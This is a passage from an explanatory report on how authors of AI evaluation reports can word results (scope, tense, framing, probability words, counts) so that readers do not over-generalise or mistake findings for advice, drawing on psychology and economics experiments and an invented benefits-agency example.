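To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to online participants and to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version). The people got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%. ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems no matter how hard people found them. The researchers then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's success on particular problems, and 222 to predict a random person's.

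On average, participants expected ChatGPT to succeed 80% of the time, which was nearly right, but they misjudged which problems it would get wrong. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of people who missed a problem, participants lowered their prediction for ChatGPT by about 3 points, when they should hardly have lowered it. They expected about 90% success on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. An official who accepts the benefits model's 92% figure could make the same mistake by assuming that all 80 errors were on difficult claims.

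Participants also read too much into single answers. They predicted how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, then saw how it did on another problem and could revise their prediction. A success raised the prediction more if the second problem was hard for people. Based on the estimated slope, a success on one of the hardest problems raised it about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure lowered the prediction more if the second problem was easy for people, but the difference was only about 5 points.

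A buyer who thinks like this will tend to adopt a model for everything or for nothing. If the model beats people at hard tasks, the buyer infers that it is more able than people and will beat them at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection (λ = 1) a buyer never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would work best.

They tested the prediction with two sets of mathematics problems, on which the success rates were as follows.

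| Problems | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

Participants made 60 practice choices and saw the result of each, then decided whether people or an AI should solve ten easy problems and ten hard ones. The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and a description in the active voice. The other half worked with a "black box", which the researchers described in the passive voice without referring to a human. The two AIs performed identically. Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black box group.

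This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the wording of a report, because people who saw the same success rates made different adoption decisions when the system's description changed. But the researchers changed the name, logo, animation and grammar together, so we can't tell which change mattered. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the AI all the problems less often when it was a black box, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Many had misjudged which problems people find hard, and the researchers added the labels "grade school" and "high school" before they ran the experiment again. Giving the AI all the problems was also a small mistake, because it would solve 13.2 of the 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using people alone.

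Projection can also make people reject a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some were stranger. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, so the difference in actual use is much less certain.

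The experiments give evaluators reason to choose examples carefully, although ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date and the failures of newer models may follow human difficulty more or less closely than its failures did. If the agency's report illustrates the model's 80 errors with one wrongly refused claim that any trainee would have got right, readers may conclude that the model is bad at everything. They may conclude that the easy claims are safe if the report opens with a difficult appeal that the model decided correctly.

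### An accuracy score helps people choose a system, not decide whether to use one

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when they see an accuracy score that may not carry over to their own task. Each of 330 online participants made 30 yes-or-no judgements on whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each judgement themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and participants didn't know how many.

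Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the poor ones. A smaller group, who always faced nine poor systems, also saw a label for the quality of the data behind each system, which identified the good one with certainty. In the terms of the benefits example, the accuracy label is a capability finding, and the data label shows whether that finding carries over to use.

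If *q* is the share of poor systems, the chance that a system with a high accuracy label is really good is

(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/3).

The table shows what this means for someone who picks at random from the systems with high labels, and how much the accuracy labels helped participants in practice.

| Poor systems out of 10 | Chance that a high-label system is good | Expected accuracy of such a system | Extra correct decisions out of 10 with accuracy labels |
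|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right without help. On that assumption, participants with accuracy labels should have used the AI in the first two cases and avoided it in the third.

The labels helped participants avoid poor systems. Among participants who used the AI, the odds of picking a poor system fell by about 91% when three systems were poor, and by more than half when six or nine were. But the labels had no clear effect on how often people used the AI. With or without labels, people used it too little when most of the systems were good and too much when most were poor. The experiment had only 50 people in each of these groups, so it could have been too small to detect an effect on use. When three systems were poor, the estimated effect was positive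 but very imprecise.

Participants who saw both labels made about three more correct decisions out of ten than those who saw none. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but didn't test these explanations.

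Like the practitioners whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed, the participants found scores more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether to use one. The practitioners knew this and looked for more evidence, which the participants couldn't do. The poor systems in the experiment were also unusually bad. On yes-or-no questions, a system that is right 15% of the time does worse than a coin toss. An agency that relies on an inflated score is more likely to get a system that is somewhat worse than it expected, and it may take much longer to notice.

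### How a description can sound like advice

The agency's managers might also take a finding as a recommendation because of how the author describes it. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, showed that a speaker's choice between two descriptions with the same literal meaning can convey information that neither one states, which psychologists call information leakage. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to guess that it was full. Similarly, an evaluator's choice between "92% correct" and "8% wrong" might reveal whether the evaluator thinks the result is good.

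Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler case in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" means that the two groups are equal, but it also makes boys the standard that girls have to meet. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report about equal test scores. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and the other half that boys do as well as girls. They then had to say which group was naturally better at mathematics.

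When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to one of these sentences. Among the 29% who didn't, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, but only 35% did after reading that boys do as well as girls. Those who did point to one were less affected, with figures of 51% and 29%.

The researchers also measured how well each person picks up implied meaning. In one task, participants read that a journalist privately believed one of two fictional groups was better at running, then guessed which version of a "just as good as" sentence he would write. People who did well on such tasks were more likely to say that the group used as the standard of comparison was better at mathematics. A second experiment found the same pattern, including for groups with no reputation for mathematics, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. The effect therefore seems to come at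 least partly from skilled reading rather than carelessness.

An evaluator who found no difference in accuracy between the benefits model and the caseworkers could write "the model is as accurate as caseworkers" or "caseworkers are as accurate as the model". The first version makes the caseworkers the standard, while the second makes it sound as if they have to justify keeping their jobs.

Readers can also move from a finding to a recommendation without prompting from the author. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, found that people tend to judge what is typical as also good, partly because of how they explain things. For example, someone explaining why people give roses on Valentine's Day is likely to mention that roses are beautiful and overlook history or marketing. If the custom exists because roses are beautiful, it seems right to give them.

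This would apply most directly to statements about what other organisations do. A reader who learns that most agencies already let a model approve claims may assume they do so because the model is good at it, and conclude that his own agency should do the same. The agencies may instead have adopted the model because they were short of staff or because a vendor persuaded them. The research applies less directly to test scores, because a statement like "the model decided 920 claims correctly" doesn't describe a common practice.

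Neither the experiments on implied meaning nor the research on "is" and "ought" used AI evaluation reports, so it is only a reasonable guess that their results apply to readers' recommendations about deployment.

### When readers are right to hear advice

Readers sometimes have good reason to take a finding as advice, because authors choose what to report and their choices are evidence of what they think. If an evaluator measures a dozen things and opens the summary with "the model decided more claims correctly than caseworkers", the evaluator probably considers that comparison important to the agency's decision and may well favour the model.

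How much a reader should infer from the sentence depends on who else would have written it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of evaluators who favour deployment would open with that comparison, but only 20% of those who oppose it. A reader who initially thought the evaluator equally likely to favour or oppose deployment should now be 75% confident that the evaluator favours it. If the evaluator knows the agency's work well, the reader also has some reason to favour deployment. The same reasoning applies with other percentages, as long as supporters are more likely than opponents to choose the sentence.

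Readers can't infer an author's views from a wording choice the author didn't make. If a template requires every evaluator to open with the comparison, supporters and opponents will write the same sentence. The inference is also weaker when the author is selling the product, since a vendor will choose flattering results whatever it thinks of them.

Readers can also draw conclusions from what an author leaves out. In economic theory, good sellers will prove their quality if doing so costs nothing, so buyers can take silence as a bad sign. The vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed also stayed silent because they feared competitors and because they lacked information about the models they had built on. An official who finds a performance section blank should therefore ask for the results before assuming they are bad.

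This defence of readers doesn't cover everything in the experiments. The people who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics results were wrong about where it would fail, even if it was understandable for newcomers to start from what they knew about people. Correctly guessing an evaluator's opinion also doesn't supply the missing premises about consequences and authority.

An experiment could help show whether readers are drawing a sensible inference from the evaluator's choice of opening result or following a general habit of treating what is as what ought to be. Researchers could give everyone the same report, but tell half the readers that the evaluator chose the opening result and the other half that a fixed template required it. Readers told about the template should recommend deployment less often than the others if the evaluator's choice matters to them, and about as often if the habit is responsible.

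## Write the finding so that its scope is plain

The evaluator who tested the benefits model could write, "AI is better than caseworkers at deciding benefit claims." This is a generic statement, one about a whole class with no quantifier such as "some" or "most". It covers all AI, all caseworkers and all benefit claims, although the evaluator tested only one model on 1,000 past claims. A reader who accepts the statement has already assumed that the result holds for other models, claims and offices.

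A scope statement prevents this by naming the model version, settings, tasks and population to which a finding applies. This information is often in the methods section, where someone who reads only the summary won't see it. As much of it as possible belongs in the same sentence as the result.

### How often authors write about "AI" in general

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating language models draw conclusions about AI as a class rather than the models tested. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to label each conclusion as specific or general, based on the paper's title and abstract.

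The two researchers then checked the language model's labels against their own for about 230 papers. The model had caught about three quarters of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the specific ones, so its count was too low. Suppose 525 of 1,000 abstracts really generalize. The model would find about 394 of them and wrongly add about 24 others, for a total of 418, or 42%. The correction works backwards from such a count to estimate the true one. The uncorrected share was similar, at 40.6% among papers whose full text was available and 42.8% among the rest.

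"About half" is a fair reading of the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.3% to 57.9%, and using only one person's labels would give an estimate of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose were used. Only two of the hand-labelled papers came from the large group outside medicine, law, coding, education and science. Without correction for that group, the estimate falls to 48.5%. The habit seems to be growing, since the share in the hand-labelled papers rose from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026.

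Some of these generic claims may be justified. Gringras and Salahshoor counted a conclusion about "AI" the same way whether a study had tested a dozen of the best models or one old one.

Generic claims can mislead readers about bad results as well as good ones. "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" is false if even one model succeeds, and the authors may have tested a weak one. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most of the test dates are guesses, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers with both a known test date and a score. Still, a negative claim about all AI can already be out of date when it is published.

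One good model is enough to support a positive claim such as "AI shows promise in tutoring", because it shows that some AI can do the task, but a school that reads the abstract may buy a cheaper model or switch off the tools the result depended on. Papers with negative and positive conclusions tested models that were about equally far behind the best available, so sceptics don't seem to be testing older models than enthusiasts. Nobody reran the tests, so we don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

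Suppose the model at the benefits agency had decided only 600 claims correctly. Managers who read "AI can't decide benefit claims" would have a reason to stop looking for a model, while managers who read "Model A decided 600 of 1,000 claims correctly" could still ask about Model B.

### The parts of the sentence

An author can widen or limit a claim at six points in the sentence. The details below are invented for the benefits example.

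| Part | Wider than the test | Limited to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "AI" or "the chatbot" | "Model A (version of 3 March 2026)" |
| Settings and tools | No mention | "with reasoning switched on, the agency's rule book and no web search" |
| Tasks | "benefit claims" | "1,000 claims drawn at random from those the agency decided in 2025" |
| Comparison group | "better than humans" | "the caseworkers who had decided those claims" |
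| Tense | "decides claims correctly" | "decided 920 claims correctly" |
| Verb | "understands the benefit rules" | "gave the decision in the answer key" |

A product name usually doesn't identify the model, because developers keep changing the model behind it. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 810 papers from 2025 whose best model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of these named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the others just said "ChatGPT". The researchers had to assume a version. When they instead guessed it from each paper's date, the median gap to the best available model fell from 10.45 points to 9.01. An agency that reads "ChatGPT" in a report also has to work out which version was tested, and has less time to do it.

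Even an exact version number means little to a reader who doesn't follow the market, so it helps to add where the model stood at the time, for example "the smaller of the developer's two current models". Gringras and Salahshoor ask authors to state this, the exact version and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that all three would take about 500 characters, or two sentences.

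Authors most often leave out the model's settings. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% disclosed in the abstract whether it was on. Among those whose full text the researchers could get, 21.2% disclosed it there. Only 5.6% of the full-text papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to any. If the benefits model scored 92% with reasoning on and the agency later turns reasoning off to save money, the 92% no longer applies to the model as the agency uses it.

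The author should say where the tasks came from and how the evaluator chose them. "Benefit claims" could include appeals, emergency payments and suspected fraud. If the evaluator left out incomplete files, a reader needs to know, because those may be the claims that take caseworkers the longest.

The comparison group needs to be described just as carefully. "Better than humans" could mean better than trainees, specialists or members of the public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against vague terms such as "users" and "workers", and recommends describing people's expertise in the subject and their experience with AI. The agency would also need to know how long the caseworkers had for each file, because a model that beats caseworkers who had eleven minutes might not beat them if they had half an hour.

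### Tense and verb

Readers treat a result in the past tense as narrower than the same result in the present. For *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic claim ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests that". On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", the past tense lowered ratings by an average of 0.36 points and hedges by 0.30. These averages include answers from two chatbots.

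The past tense also raised the credibility of conclusions slightly, by 0.05 points, while hedges lowered it by 0.14 points. Writing "decided" instead of "decides" is therefore unlikely to make a finding less credible.

The past tense may help least with the readers who most need to see a finding's limits. When the tense changed, psychologists lowered their ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by about half a point more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by about a quarter of a point more. An earlier study of laypeople, which Peters and colleagues cite, found no difference between the two tenses. A procurement manager may be closer to the laypeople than to the psychologists, so the author shouldn't rely on tense to limit the claim.

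The past tense can also mislead. One participant thought that "was an effective treatment" might mean the treatment had stopped working. "The model was accurate" could be misread in the same way. Giving the date and the count prevents this, because "in April 2026, the model decided 920 of 1,000 claims correctly" doesn't suggest that the model has since got worse.

The verb affects the finding's accuracy. "Understands the benefit rules" describes how the model reaches its decisions, but the evaluator only compared those decisions with an answer key. "Can decide benefit claims" is closer to the evidence, though it leaves out the 80 claims the model got wrong.

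Critics of human-sounding verbs also worry that such wording makes readers overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, with 815 responses in the final sample. Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version described the systems in human terms, and the other had the same content without those terms. For instance, "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them".

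Participants answered the same kinds of question before and after reading. The 13 outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it could replace doctors, teachers and other workers, whether anyone can test it properly for safety, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The combined data for both technologies favoured no meaningful effect of the wording on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

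The results for each type of system were less certain because the groups were smaller.

| Articles about | Favoured an effect | Favoured no effect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 1 (weakly) | 7 | 5 |
| Recommendation systems | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The one weak effect was on a question about teachers' competence. When Hou and colleagues compared the two types directly, they found no evidence that the wording mattered more for one than the other on any outcome. The data favoured no difference on four outcomes and were inconclusive on nine.

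Participants could change their minds. After reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI, another group viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The content of the articles seems to have mattered more than whether they said the systems "thought" or "processed".

None of the 13 outcomes was a decision about deploying a particular system, and the articles were general journalism and company material that reported no test results. A verb usually used for people could still matter in a sentence about a score. For now, the best reason to write "gave the decision in the answer key" is that it accurately describes what happened.

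### A template for the whole sentence

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating the result of a trial that randomly gives some people access to AI. The author fills in these parts, in this order:

- the people and the task
- the kind of AI access they were assigned
- the estimated effect, with its confidence interval, and the human outcome it concerns
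- what the researchers compared it with
- the period of the study
- the scope beyond which readers would need more evidence

If a claim won't fit this form, the author has probably gone further than the study allows.

Suppose the agency runs such a trial with 200 caseworkers and gives a random half of them the model's advice. The finding could read:

> Among 200 caseworkers deciding new claims at the agency from June to August 2026, being assigned Model A's advice increased correct decisions by an estimated 3 per 100 claims (95% confidence interval 1 to 5), compared with deciding without it. Applying this result to other offices or later versions of the model requires more evidence.

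The 920 correct decisions don't fit the template, because nobody assigned caseworkers to anything. The word "caused" has to go, since the test can't show what would happen to caseworkers' decisions if they had the model. The outcome also has to change from something people did to something the model did. The other parts survive:

> In a test in April 2026, Model A (version of 3 March 2026) matched the answer key on 920 of 1,000 claims drawn at random from those the agency decided in 2025. The model had reasoning switched on and the agency's rule book, but no web search. The caseworkers who had decided those claims matched the key on 900.

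A manager who read only "AI improves benefit decisions" could take either result as a reason to have the model advise caseworkers or to let it decide alone.

The guidelines apply similar rules to the title, which should name the design, the population, the AI tool and the comparison. For the agency's test, "Model A and caseworkers on 1,000 past benefit claims" names most of these. A title such as "Can AI decide benefit claims?" names none of them, and an official who sees only that title will probably assume the answer is yes or no. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are better or easier for readers to understand.

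### What an overstated description does to readers

The examples so far concern wording that is too broad, but readers also respond to descriptions that make a system sound better than it is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 Americans each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. Before they started, they saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the page for the model they were about to use, a third saw one for a better model, and the rest saw one for a worse model.

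The page changed what people expected. Those who saw the better model's page gave an average rating of 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use, compared with 3.96 for those who saw the worse model's page. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Participants then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the gap between the two groups' ratings was smaller but hadn't closed.

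The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the page. How much people changed their ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, and had little to do with the quality of the work.

These outcomes are closer to a deployment decision than the ones about AI and society, because people who find a tool useful are more likely to want it. But Morabito and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether an organisation should adopt the model. The landing page also gave many participants false information, so the experiment didn't compare two truthful descriptions of one result. Still, it gives evaluators a reason to name the model they tested. Someone who reads that "AI" decided 920 claims correctly may picture the most famous model on the market, even if the evaluator tested a small, cheap one. Unlike the participants,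 managers who only read the report won't have three tasks in which to correct that impression.

The experiment closest to an evaluator's problem comes from medicine. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took abstracts whose conclusions made a cancer treatment sound successful, although the trial hadn't found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the overstatement, then randomly gave 300 clinicians either an original or a rewritten version.

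Clinicians who read an overstated abstract rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they rated the trial as less rigorous. They were also more interested in reading the full article.

This matters for evaluation reports because the readers were professionals and both versions reported the same results. If clinicians who know how to read a trial can be swayed by its conclusion, procurement officers reading about an unfamiliar benchmark probably can be too. The effect was modest, though, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The clinicians also rated a treatment's benefit and didn't say whether they would prescribe it.

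### What narrow wording costs

The full statement of the agency's result is 59 words long, while "AI is better than caseworkers at deciding benefit claims" is 9. Few people will remember 59 words or repeat them in a meeting. An author who needs a short version can write, "Model A decided 92% of 1,000 past claims correctly, and caseworkers 90%." That is three words longer than the generic claim, and it keeps the model, the tasks and the comparison group. The version date and the settings can go in the next sentence, though somebody summarising the report may drop them.

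A more serious drawback is that readers may ignore a result that does apply to them. In the study by Peters and colleagues, 16% of the human participants chose the past tense as the best way to report a finding, and 64% chose "this study suggests". Many wanted wording that neither extended the finding to everyone nor confined it to the people studied. One objected that "was" made it sound as if the findings applied only to those people. If the benefits model would do just as well on next year's claims, a manager who assumes the test result applies only to 2025 will give up a useful tool.

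If there is evidence that the result generalizes, the author can report it. That is better than going back to "AI", which would broaden the claim without giving the manager a reason to believe it. Suppose the evaluator also tested three other models and a second sample of claims from 2024. "All four models decided more than 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly in both years" is a much wider claim than the original, and its scope is still plain. If the evaluator tested only Model A on one year's claims, the manager's doubt is reasonable.

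Narrow wording is usually better because overly broad wording is harder for readers to correct. When a finding refers only to "AI", readers often can't work out which model was tested or how it was set up, even from the methods section, since nearly four in five of the full-text papers on reasoning models didn't disclose whether reasoning was on. Readers who think a finding is too narrow can ask the evaluator for results on other models or years.

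## Choose the numbers, probability words and comparisons

After naming the model, the settings and the claims, an evaluator still has to choose how to express the result. "92% correct", "8% wrong", "usually right" and "better than caseworkers" could all describe the same 1,000 decisions. Researchers have tested choices like these in medicine, hiring, forecasting and economics, sometimes by asking people what they would advise, but none of these studies used an AI evaluation report.

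### Success rates and failure rates

People often judge something more favourably when they read its success rate rather than its failure rate, although each rate implies the other. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, cites an experiment in which job candidates were more willing to accept a job after reading that 85% of its employees were satisfied than after reading that 15% were dissatisfied. A writer's choice of rate may also reveal an opinion, as calling a glass "half empty" does.

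Sánchez Olszewski tested whether this happens with AI recommendations by asking 750 people to act as recruiters. For each candidate, they saw grades, work experience and an AI's estimate, then decided whether to offer an interview. Some read the chance of success ("80% probability of success"), some read the chance of failure ("20% probability of failure"), and the rest saw both in a table. The frame made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI, either in the whole sample or among the 360 people who passed both attention checks.

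Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the details about each candidate drew attention away from the frame. In older experiments that did find an effect, people knew little except the rate, such as the percentage of shots a basketball player had made. If he is right, a manager who reads only a headline percentage is more likely to be swayed by the frame than one who reads the whole report.

The experiment doesn't show that frames are harmless in capability reports. Its percentages described the candidate's chances, whereas "92% correct" describes the AI. Its measure of agreement could also have hidden an effect. Participants agreed with the AI if they invited a candidate it rated at 50% or above, or turned down one it rated lower. If the failure frame made every candidate look worse, people would agree with the AI more often about weak candidates and less often about strong ones, and the two changes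 could cancel out.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by giving both counts, "920 correct and 80 wrong". Counts also help when the report compares two results. The benefits model was 2 percentage points more accurate than the caseworkers and made 20% fewer mistakes. Both statements are true, but the second sounds much more like a reason to deploy. If the report says that the model made 80 mistakes per 1,000 claims and the caseworkers made 100, readers can work out both figures. They can also see that using the model would avoid 1,000 mistakes a year if the agency decided 50,000 claims a year and the error rates held.

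### Words that point towards yes or no

Probability words suggest how likely an outcome is, and they also draw attention to either its happening or its not happening. Psychologists call this second property directionality. "It is possible that the model will cope with appeals" draws attention to the model coping, while "it is not certain that the model will cope with appeals" draws attention to it failing. Readers agree more about a phrase's direction than about the probability it suggests. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) cites a study in which people's translations of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%, yet almost everyone hears "uncertain" as pointing towards no.

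You can test a probability word by adding "because" to the sentence and seeing what reasons follow. People explain why something is "possible" by giving reasons it might happen, and why it is "uncertain" by giving reasons it might not.

Whether a phrase points toward an outcome or away from it (its directionality) can matter more than the probability it conveys. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his research, Teigen (2025) describes two forecasters. One said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was not quite certain. Two thirds of the people he asked thought "not quite certain" meant the higher probability. But when he told another group that the price had reached $20, two thirds thought the forecaster who said "possible" had been more right.

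The experiment that comes closest to a deployment recommendation is about migraine. In Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, a patient called Marianne is considering a new and controversial treatment. Participants read one description of its chances and said whether they would advise her to try it. Teigen's review gives these results:

| Description of the treatment's chance of helping | Would advise trying it |
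|---|---|
| "Some possibility" | Nearly all |
| A numerical probability | 58% |
| "Quite uncertain" | About a third |

The researchers took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%, so they attributed the difference in advice to directionality. People given the number were more evenly split, perhaps because they had to decide for themselves whether such a chance was worth taking. However, participants knew little else about the treatment, and a manager with a full evaluation report would have more information.

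People tend to disregard events that an author calls "unlikely", according to recent work that Teigen describes in his lecture. He recommends saying that such an event has a "low probability", which keeps readers' attention on the chance that it will happen. A regulator reading an evaluator's report could therefore pay more attention to "there is a low probability that the model would help an attacker" than to "the model is unlikely to help an attacker".

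"Can" needs particular care because capability reports use it so often. Teigen and his colleagues showed people the results of a test in which 100 batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Asked how long a battery *can* last, people tended to choose 3.5 hours, although as few as 5–10% of the batteries had lasted that long. An evaluator could similarly write that a model "can" do a task it completed once in twenty attempts. That wording is a useful warning if one success would be dangerous, but it would mislead someone choosing an office tool. "Completed the task in 1 of 20 attempts" is informative in both cases.

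Giving an upper or lower limit on a number also hints at whether the number is high or low. "More than 900 correct" suggests a lot, and "fewer than 950 correct" suggests a shortfall, but both are true of 920. Reporting "920 correct" avoids the hint.

When authors have to use words for probability, Teigen advises them to describe the outcome from both sides, such as "likely, but far from certain". He also cites other researchers who recommend putting the number first and the word after it. Some phrases are too vague to help even then. One of his examples is "it cannot be ruled out", which gives readers almost no idea how probable something is, although it can also serve as a standard for decisions.

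### Labels that change the number beside them

Medicine leaflets show what happens when readers get a word for a rate. European regulators have tied words such as "common" and "rare" to defined numerical ranges, but patients don't read them that way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, review an experiment with 120 people taking statins. These were their average estimates of how often a side effect occurs:

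| Word | Estimate from the word | Estimate from the equivalent number |
|---|---|---|
| "Common" | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| "Rare" | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Four other experiments, with more than 750 people in all, also found that words led to large overestimates. In a related study of over-the-counter medicines, the wording that regulators recommend affected people's intentions as well as their beliefs. But Yang and colleagues found little evidence about whether people then take their medicines differently. An evaluator who writes that wrongful refusals are "rare" to reassure the agency could make them sound more frequent than the count would.

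Adding the number doesn't fully solve the problem. In a trial with 339 people, combining the word with a numerical range raised estimates for every cancer drug side effect the researchers asked about, and four of the increases were statistically significant.

A label can also change what people expect a patient to decide when the number stays the same. Olchowska-Kotala (2019), in *Verbal Descriptions Accompanying Numeric Information About the Risk*, gave 224 adults a doctor's explanation of colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in 1 patient in 1,000. The doctor described the risk as "low", "not high", "high" or "not low" before giving the number. Participants then judged whether the patient would have the procedure, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was 3.41 with "low" or "not high" and 2.45 with "high" or "not low". Softening the label, for example from "low" to "not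 high", made no difference.

In an earlier experiment with 375 students, she included a version with no label. For both procedures she described, the average decision in that version fell between the averages for the reassuring and alarming labels. Participants were predicting somebody else's choice, so the effect on their own could be smaller. Still, the label added a judgement that the number didn't contain. The word "only" in "an error rate of only 8%" also adds a judgement, because it implies a standard without stating it.

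Probability words can also make a good prospect seem less valuable. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2 and asked for the lowest price they would accept for them. When the chance of winning was medium or high, people who read a phrase such as "likely" valued the ticket less than people who read a number such as 75%, even when they translated the phrase correctly. A buyer who reads that a model is "likely" to decide a claim correctly may therefore undervalue the model, although valuing a model is much more complicated than valuing a lottery ticket.

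### What it means when an expert avoids numbers

Authors who want a result to look better than it is also have a reason to prefer words to numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, gave 145 researchers, mostly academics, the results of real policy studies. In one, a letter had raised health insurance take-up by 1.2 percentage points. Each researcher wrote a number for a policymaker and chose a description from a menu that ran from terms like "tiny" to "very large". They then said which message they would rather send.

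Policymakers Lab's *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* summarizes a study in which researchers chose whether to describe an effect to a policymaker in numbers or words. One group was more likely to earn a bonus if the policymaker guessed the true effect. The other group was more likely to earn it if the policymaker guessed high, and the instructions asked them to imagine that they wanted a grant or the policymaker's attention. Researchers rewarded for accuracy preferred words 12.5% of the time, compared with 41% for those rewarded for persuasion.

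Thaler and colleagues think that words let people exaggerate without feeling that they have lied. Someone who knows an event has a 57% chance may be unwilling to write "66%" but happy to write "probable". In a companion experiment, members of the public who were paid to persuade also switched from exact numbers to ranges such as "between 55 and 65 percent", which includes the true value but suggests a higher one.

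The 66 policymakers who received the messages guessed effects 22% larger when their researcher had a reason to persuade them, although the estimate is uncertain because so few policymakers took part. Knowing about the motive helped members of the public only a little. In an earlier version of the paper, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) report that 79% of the effect remained when readers knew what the sender was paid to do.

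Suppose a reader thinks that one evaluator in five wants to persuade. If evaluators behaved like these researchers, seeing words instead of a number should raise that suspicion from 20% to about 45%. It shouldn't make the reader certain, because accurate authors use words too. The experiment gave every sender an exact number, but an evaluator may not have one. An evaluator who is asked whether a model will still work after next year's change in the law can only give a judgement, and writing "62%" would make it look like a measurement. The experiment also doesn't show how often experts want to persuade in other settings.

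If an agency reads that a model's accuracy is "substantially higher" than its caseworkers', the sensible response is to ask the vendor for the two counts. The vendor should be able to supply them. If it has them and won't share them, that is a better reason for suspicion than the word "substantially".

### One model, three time horizons

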